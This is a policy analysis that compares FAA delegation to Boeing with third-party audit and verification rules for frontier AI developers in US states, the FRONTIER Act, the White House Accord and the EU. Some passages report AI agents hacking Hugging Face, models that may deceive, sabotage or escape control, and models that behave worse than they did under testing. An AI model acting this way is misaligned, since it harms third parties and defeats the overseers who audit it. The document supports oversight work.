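The 2020 law required the FAA to convene an expert panel on the companies that design and build large airliners under an ODA. The panel had 24 seats, for independent experts and people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers. It could enter company premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. It needed the support of ten members to report a finding and 18 to make a recommendation, so its criticisms had fairly broad support.

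In its February 2024 report on Boeing, the panel credited the company with restructuring the management of its delegates, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about pay and in the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first. According to The Air Current, the panel said this influenced how well delegates could do their job.

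The panel's findings are probably the best evidence on the reforms, because it could question the delegates directly. The findings suggest that Boeing had become better at protecting delegates, but a company can still retaliate by giving a delegate a small pay rise or a poor ranking, and the delegate would find it hard to prove that this was retaliation.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing workers had removed the plug for a repair and reinstalled it without four bolts. The workers had not recorded the removal, so nobody knew to inspect the plug. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and said weak FAA enforcement and auditing had contributed.

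The accident shows little about whether delegates had become more independent, because it was a factory error rather than a flaw in an approved design. Since 2019, the FAA had also taken over from Boeing's delegates the job of issuing each new 737 MAX's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA still missed the missing bolts at this final approval because interior panels already hid the plug. To catch the error, an FAA inspector would have had to be on the factory floor earlier or notice that repair records were missing.

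In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the delegate had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is correct, interference with delegates continued after Congress had banned it, but the FAA found out and acted.

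Later that month the FAA gave back part of Boeing's authority. From September 29, Boeing's delegates could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The agency said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production, a sensible use of their time after the door plug accident.

Alternating weeks also let the FAA compare its own findings with the delegates'. If its inspectors regularly found more defects in their weeks, that would suggest the delegates were too lenient. But Boeing knows the schedule and could save troublesome aircraft for the delegates' weeks. Assigning aircraft at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors, would make the comparison more reliable.

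### Testing the case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that companies have the expertise. The MAX case largely supports them, since Boeing employees noticed the repeated activation, false sensor readings and slow pilot reactions. FAA engineers, who knew the aircraft less well, might have missed all three. The committee itself recommended better training, closer supervision and easier ways for delegates to raise concerns with the FAA.

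However, the FAA needs enough expertise of its own to understand what the delegates tell it and to decide which work to keep. In February 2016, a Boeing delegate complained in an email that there was no confidence that the FAA understood what it was accepting or rejecting.

The other argument is the safety record of American airlines, which made more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger fatality in that period. This is strong evidence that American air travel was very safe, but weaker evidence that ODA was good at approving new designs, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to safety and most of the aircraft flying in those years had designs older than ODA. The record also excludes the MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft.

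For judging certification, the number of new designs matters more than the number of flights, and new designs are few. Suppose one new design in ten has a hidden fatal flaw. A regulator that approved five designs would still have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding a disaster. The 787 and the 737 MAX were both certified under ODA, and both were later grounded over safety problems. Two cases are too few for an estimate, and the committee accepted that ODA did not cause every fault in them.

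The 787 also shows that closer attention from the FAA does not guarantee safety. The agency knew the aircraft's lithium batteries were a fire risk and set nine special conditions for them in 2007. In January 2013, batteries on two of the aircraft overheated or caught fire. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery failure, and that the FAA's review had missed this.

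Manufacturers can also influence tests that the FAA runs itself. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the MAX's recertification after the two crashes, when the FAA and Boeing were both under intense scrutiny.

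## Frontier AI: what the laws require and which offices must check it

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers, usually based on the computing power used to train a model and the company's revenue. Most of the laws require developers to publish a safety framework describing which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level. These rules are plan-based, so checking them takes both plan review and compliance inspection.

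As of late November 2026, no American law in force requires frontier AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, in 2028.

| Law or plan | Status in late November 2026 | Outside check of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None required |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Signed, first deadlines in May 2027 | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | None required |
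| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Yearly compliance audit |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Yearly compliance audit, and continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Promised, without standards for auditors |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | The European Commission may appoint experts |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor the developer chooses

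The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027. The framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

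The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning that a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

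Each year the developer must hire a third-party auditor to report whether it has "substantially complied" with the framework requirements. The auditor lists any material deviations and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), assesses the company's internal controls. But the act only requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches each topic, and sets no minimum thresholds or safeguards. A developer that promised a weak test for biological risks could pass the audit by running it on time.

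The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did. The act does not limit how many years the same auditor can serve or provide for back-checks. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but no state office approves them beforehand.

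The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General.

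These officials can also ask to see the report, but the act says they get it "with redactions". (Another clause keeps any unredacted audit reports in their possession out of public records, so the drafters apparently expected them to hold some.) The developer can remove trade secrets and material that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must justify each redaction, but the act has no procedure for disputing one. The regulator may therefore know less about a serious problem than the developer or the auditor.

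A bad audit does not automatically lead to a corrective plan or another audit. The Attorney General can sue a developer that broke its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Bad publicity from a published report may be a stronger deterrent if redactions leave the main findings readable.

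### California: rules for auditors but no duty to hire one

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). The emergency office also receives summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (California Legislature, *SB 53*).

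An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's supporters dropped the audit requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California now receives documents from developers but has no regular way to verify them. It depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and any investigations the Attorney General chooses to open.

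On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone conducting a covered AI audit in California to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq reports that auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

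Registration is a weaker check than accreditation. The applicant lists its services, procedures and qualifications, but Mondaq's account describes no test of whether the applicant can do the work. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. Auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks can gain government approval as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law allows IVOs to reuse substantially similar audits, which saves work but could pass on an earlier auditor's mistakes.

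Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If a developer does and someone sues it over harm from a model, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This incentive may attract developers that fear lawsuits, but a lenient audit could also help in court unless the judge looks closely at its quality.

Neither state requires developers to be audited by an auditor it has approved. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but does not approve the auditors. California will approve auditors, but using them is voluntary.

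SB 813 originally gave the agency until January 2028 to certify IVOs, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). On September 18, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its application rules and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 (Executive Order N-9-26). The order also moved up the deadline for the auditor registry, but Mondaq gives the new date as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another.

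The same order asked the agency and a group of experts to examine stronger measures. One was to place IVOs inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing access. Another was a government-verified way to shut down a dangerous model.

### What the Californian report recommends

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, released on November 18, proposes replacing the voluntary scheme with mandatory verification. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

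The report recommends licensing IVOs and making the licence revocable if an IVO loses its independence or technical expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. That would fix the main weakness in the Illinois reporting rules.

The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Assigning auditors would relieve some of this pressure.

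The experiment in Gujarat supports this idea, but only as part of a package with a fixed fee, central payment and back-checks. Gujarat also had many audit firms. If only two or three organizations are competent to assess a frontier model, the state will have little choice about which to assign, and a developer can guess which it will be. As with company accounts, an assignment for several years would probably work better than a new one each year.

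The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, rather than to a central pool that pays auditors, as in Gujarat. If the surcharge were 10 percent, a developer would pay the state $100,000 on a $1 million audit and $500,000 on a $5 million audit. If developers can choose their auditors and negotiate the price, the surcharge slightly discourages thorough audits. This matters less if the state sets the fee and decides how much work an audit must include.

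Other recommendations would give the state more power after a bad finding. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days.

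None of this is binding, and legislators cannot introduce bills until December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention auditors, so the recommendations on verification may be harder to enact.

### New York and Virginia

New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to California's SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like California, New York does not require an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement in Illinois's law its most significant departure from the two earlier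 laws.

Virginia's first step is to study how it could license independent AI auditors. A 2026 law, HB 797, assigned the study to a legislative commission, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act and its three tiers

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also has all the duties of the ones below it:

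| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
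| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed IVO continually assess whether its protections are adequate |

The sponsors tied coverage to AI spending to spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This test can also cover young companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not in Illinois. But a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would not be large under either standard, however capable its model.

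The bill would also replace much of the state legislation by stopping states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the first Illinois audits might never take place.

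### Compliance or adequacy

The bill separates the yearly audit of large developers from the assessment of very large developers. The audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. As in Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor, who does not need a government licence. The assessment checks whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough.

Compliance is much easier to audit. If the framework promises a cybersecurity test before each release, the auditor can look for the test, its date and its result. Two competent auditors should usually agree. But a developer can comply fully and still be dangerous, just as the 737 MAX was dangerous even though Boeing followed the established certification process.

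Adequacy is closer to what the public wants to know, but judging it requires a standard. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple expected-value reading, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. It would therefore pass at 4 percent, which most people would probably consider far too high.

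No one can measure that chance with much confidence either. One assessor might reasonably estimate it at 1 percent and another at 10, and they would reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer that chooses its own IVO could look for an optimistic one.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, and could turn parts of the vague standard into specific tests. Such tests would make assessments more consistent, but they would become outdated faster and bring back the drawbacks of a fixed checklist.

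### Licensing the assessors

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with changes in technology. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Independence could be hard to establish, because a specialized IVO would earn most of its income from a few AI companies and would lose a large share of it if one left. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, but leaves the details to the Under Secretary.

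Its reporting rules are stronger than those in Illinois. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Officials can demand the unredacted version and supporting materials. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any weaknesses, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the proposed corrections are enough. If an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report the change within seven days.

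If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend work on the model, first for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding, for 90 days at a time. The maximum penalty is $10 million per violation per day for disobeying such an order, and $1 million a day for most other violations of the assessment rules.

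The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. These back-checks are probably the bill's best protection against lenient IVOs, but the bill does not set a minimum number, so an Under Secretary with few staff or a small budget might rarely order them.

An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. But the bill gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, a small assessor might be unable to get insurance and would refuse the work. The drawback is that a careless IVO risks its licence and reputation but would not have to pay damages for a catastrophe.

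### Whether enough assessors will exist

The bill handles the timing better than the Defense Department did with its contractors. The assessment duty would not start until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with capacity to take on a client. But that first licence would set the start date for every very large developer, even if the IVO could serve only one of them.

GAO would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. The opinion newsletter amuse on X calls this review useful but late, because it would examine a concentrated market after it had formed. This criticism is only partly fair, because the agency would probably report before the assessments became compulsory. GAO's first report would be due a year after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write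 the licensing rules, and developers would then have another year after the first licence.

The newsletter's proposals would still help. They call for Congress to require published waiting times and to consider letting a developer carry valid evidence from one assessor to another. Published waiting times would have settled much of the argument over whether defence contractors faced a shortage. Portable evidence would make it easier for developers to leave a slow or incompetent assessor, but also a strict one.

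OpenAI supports the bill's independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Large companies may favour rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, as amuse on X warns. The bill reduces this risk by requiring an IVO only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

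### Direct government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. According to amuse on X, he has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. Government reviewers would not depend on the developer for their next contract, and they could use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private assessor might not be allowed to see.

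A small government office could review the few companies that the strictest AI rules would cover, if it had the right people. The usual objection is that such an office would become a bottleneck, as the chemical security office did, but that office had thousands of plans to review. An AI office would have to compete with the AI companies for experts, and a government that depends on the developers' own experts could end up in the FAA's position with Boeing.

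The two approaches could also be combined, with licensed IVOs doing the continuing work inside each company and government specialists repeating the most important tests. The FRONTIER Act's power to order extra assessments is a step in this direction, although the Act envisages IVOs carrying them out.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of checking. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team tests whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

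The accord has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The National Law Review points out that it sets no standards for the auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultant for a short review and never releasing the report.

The accord may still be useful as a starting point for legislation. The signatories have accepted in principle that outsiders should test their controls, and the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. That makes it harder for them to argue later that outside assessment is impossible.

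### The European Union: the Commission can choose the evaluator

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

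The act does not require a yearly independent audit. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, commits its signatories to using independent outside evaluators in many cases. Signatories don't need one if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. They normally choose the evaluator themselves.

The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of a scientific panel that advises it and can alert it to dangerous models. The developer must then give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The EU is the only regime in the table above where a law already in force lets the government choose the outside evaluator.

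After a bad finding, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the limit would be €1.5 billion, hundreds of times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

The law gives the Commission these strong powers but lets it decide when to use them. A developer whose documents look complete might go years without the Commission ordering an outside evaluation.

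### The offices that would do the checking

Some of the offices with experience testing models cannot compel a developer to cooperate, while some state offices that can take legal action have mainly dealt with other subjects.

| Office | Its job in checking frontier AI | Developers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the Commission | Supervise general-purpose models, request information and evaluate models | All that offer such models in the EU, with stricter duties for systemic risk |
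| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and do research, without statutory powers over developers | Those that agree to take part |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Test models and develop standards, mainly through voluntary agreements | Those that agree to take part |
| California Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Receive incident reports and enforce SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
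| California Government Operations Agency | Register auditors and approve IVOs | None directly; it oversees auditors |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Oversee developers under the RAISE Act | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Receive disclosures, incident reports and redacted audits | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million |
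| Proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | License IVOs, set minimum requirements and receive their reports | All three federal tiers |

Each law covers only a small number of developers. Judging by the thresholds, the main duties in the American laws probably apply to between five and 20 companies. Illinois will publish a list of the companies that file a disclosure statement, which will be the state's first official count.

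If only ten large developers operate in Illinois, the state will still receive ten redacted audit reports and about 40 quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use each year. Officials must also review every incident report developers submit. The act does not set a staffing level for this work or require any of the staff to be AI specialists.

Illinois charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. The agency estimates the cost and divides it among them, along with any shortfall from earlier years. If ten companies with over $500 million in revenue each shared a budget of $10 million, the smallest would pay at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. The agency is therefore more likely to be short of qualified people than of money.

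The federal bill would provide less funding. Its fees on large developers would cover only the registration system, so the Under Secretary would need money from elsewhere, presumably from Congress, to license IVOs, read their reports and follow up on their warnings.

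## Frontier AI: outside checks so far and the staff that full verification would need

Outsiders have tested many frontier AI models, but they have rarely checked whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the outside checks made up to December 2025 and concluded that rigorous auditing of AI developers did not yet exist. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if developers had to buy audits.

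### Model tests and reviews of risk reports

Most outside evaluators have had only black-box access, meaning they send the model questions and study its answers, as any customer could. The British and American government institutes, METR and Apollo Research have had more access when testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Some evaluators could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Some also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals of dangerous requests. But evaluators had minimal access to staff, and Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in these exercises.

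Tests can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users, but not whether the developer will delay the release over the result or whether thieves could copy the model. A reassuring result is also weak evidence, because the model might behave worse than it did in testing. Testers rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days, and developers sometimes changed the model during the test.

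A few reviews have come closer to an audit. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. For another analysis, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize drafts of its risk assessment for its gpt-oss model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A rival has the necessary expertise, but it may be lenient because the company it tests may test its models next.

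In these reviews, outsiders judged whether a company's case for one model was convincing. To audit safety practices, they would also need to check whether employees use the safeguards the document describes, including on models the company never sells. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, or 18 person-days if all three were there every day.

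OpenAI could redact the report before publication. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers can therefore see where the important gaps are, but not what was removed.

OpenAI also defined the incident period as July 7 to 13, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) covers June 26 to July 13, so the investigators apparently looked at some earlier events too. This extension was useful because a company that sets the period alone could leave out early warnings.

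The investigation used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web. That excludes the investigators' time. At an assumed $2,000 per person-day, $400,000 would buy 200 days of human work, about eleven times the maximum time on site. Using AI probably let three people examine far more than they could have read themselves. But the model they used came from the same family as the agents that carried out the attack, so it may have shared some of their faults. Investigators who rely on a company's credits may also have to stop if the company stops providing them.

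Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air accident. METR itself has called for fuller investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months.

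| Outside check | What outsiders examine | What an audit of safety practices would add |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | What one model can do and tends to do | Whether the developer acts on the results and controls its other models |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's evidence and reasoning about a model | Whether employees apply the safeguards described |
| Incident investigation | What happened during a particular failure | Whether the developer's controls work at other times |

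### How a clean result can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean judging a whole company by one part of it. A developer has many models at once, including experimental ones that only its employees use. Evaluators may find the public model safe while a riskier one runs inside the company. The public product can also change soon after the test, for example if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

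Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it when a user splits it into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. A developer may protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, less securely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

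For these reasons, the paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of chip use could reveal a large undisclosed training run. Offshore safety auditors take a similar approach when they find a faulty sling and investigate why the company's own checks missed it.

### Four levels of assurance

The authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it:

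| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, plus some internal documents | There are no glaring problems with that system | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems in more depth for at least some months, decision records, and staff in several departments | The company followed its stated process in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
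| AAL-3, high | All models, including their weights, and any decision or process, over several years | The main safety claims hold and there are no large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The claims hold even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

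At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. The paper counts METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at this level. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews employees about how they make decisions in practice, and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. These checks would catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud.

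AAL-3 gives auditors the authority to look at anything, and someone other than the developer must pay them. AAL-4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Its date for AAL-2 depended on better protection of trade secrets and more standardized methods. The investigation at OpenAI took days rather than months and concerned a single incident, so it doesn't show that audits have reached AAL-2.

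They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the Illinois threshold, would spend 0.2 percent of it on a $1 million audit. Developers can probably afford these audits but may not be able to find people to do them.

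### Accreditation and a board to inspect auditors

One proposed accreditation program would teach every auditor the basics of AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, then let auditors qualify in specialties such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. The proposal includes training graduate students and professors to work on audits part-time, because they already have many of the technical skills. A firm would not need every skill in-house, because a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

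They also want a private nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, but the nonprofit could pay higher salaries than a government office. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members.

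One inspection method they suggest is to have a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The Gujarat experiment supports this more than it supports inspecting an auditor's papers. Many model tests are easy to repeat if the developer keeps the exact version that the auditor tested. A judgement about a company's safety culture is much harder to repeat, because employees may give different answers the next time.

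### The developers' concerns

Leading developers formed the Frontier Model Forum, which has issued an initial statement of best practices for outside assessment. The forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues use a similar definition but also include the systems built around a model, such as its filters and tools. This difference affects what an auditor examines, because a change to a filter can make a product more dangerous even when the model stays the same.

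Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An auditor who works for several of them could carry trade secrets from one to another, and stolen weights or test results could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on secure devices, with penalties for leaks.

Evaluators have already had security problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how attackers used METR's access to a developer's models for three weeks in 2026. METR had trouble distinguishing the theft from its own heavy use. Separately, it accidentally loaded sensitive model data into a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug. METR found no evidence that anyone had obtained sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask for better security before sharing more.

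Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment, so an auditor needs some way to challenge a refusal to share information. The paper proposes quick arbitration. If a company still withholds it without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

### What evaluators say about their own independence

Even an evaluator who takes no fee has a conflict of interest, because a developer can deny access to its next model. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. METR's Rif Saurous described similar pressure to Californian senators.

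More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. If several groups have this access, a lenient group risks another one finding what it left out.

Many AI experts also have a financial conflict of interest because they own shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit, but would let others on the team keep theirs if they disclose them. A complete ban might leave too few experts. In some other fields, regulators worry when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20 percent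 from each, which is above both thresholds.

The paper lists others who could pay instead of the developer: insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator, or an industry body that collects a levy. It doesn't choose one, because there is little evidence on how these would work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists favours pooling money from companies and governments, and Anthropic has endorsed this too, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

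A pool seems the best of these options for catastrophic risks. An insurer has a strong interest in accurate audits, but only up to the limit of its policy. If it covers $500 million of damage, a $100 billion disaster costs it no more than a $1 billion one. A pool also resembles the arrangement in Gujarat. But it would not solve the problem of access unless the law or whoever runs the pool also decides which evaluator the developer must admit.

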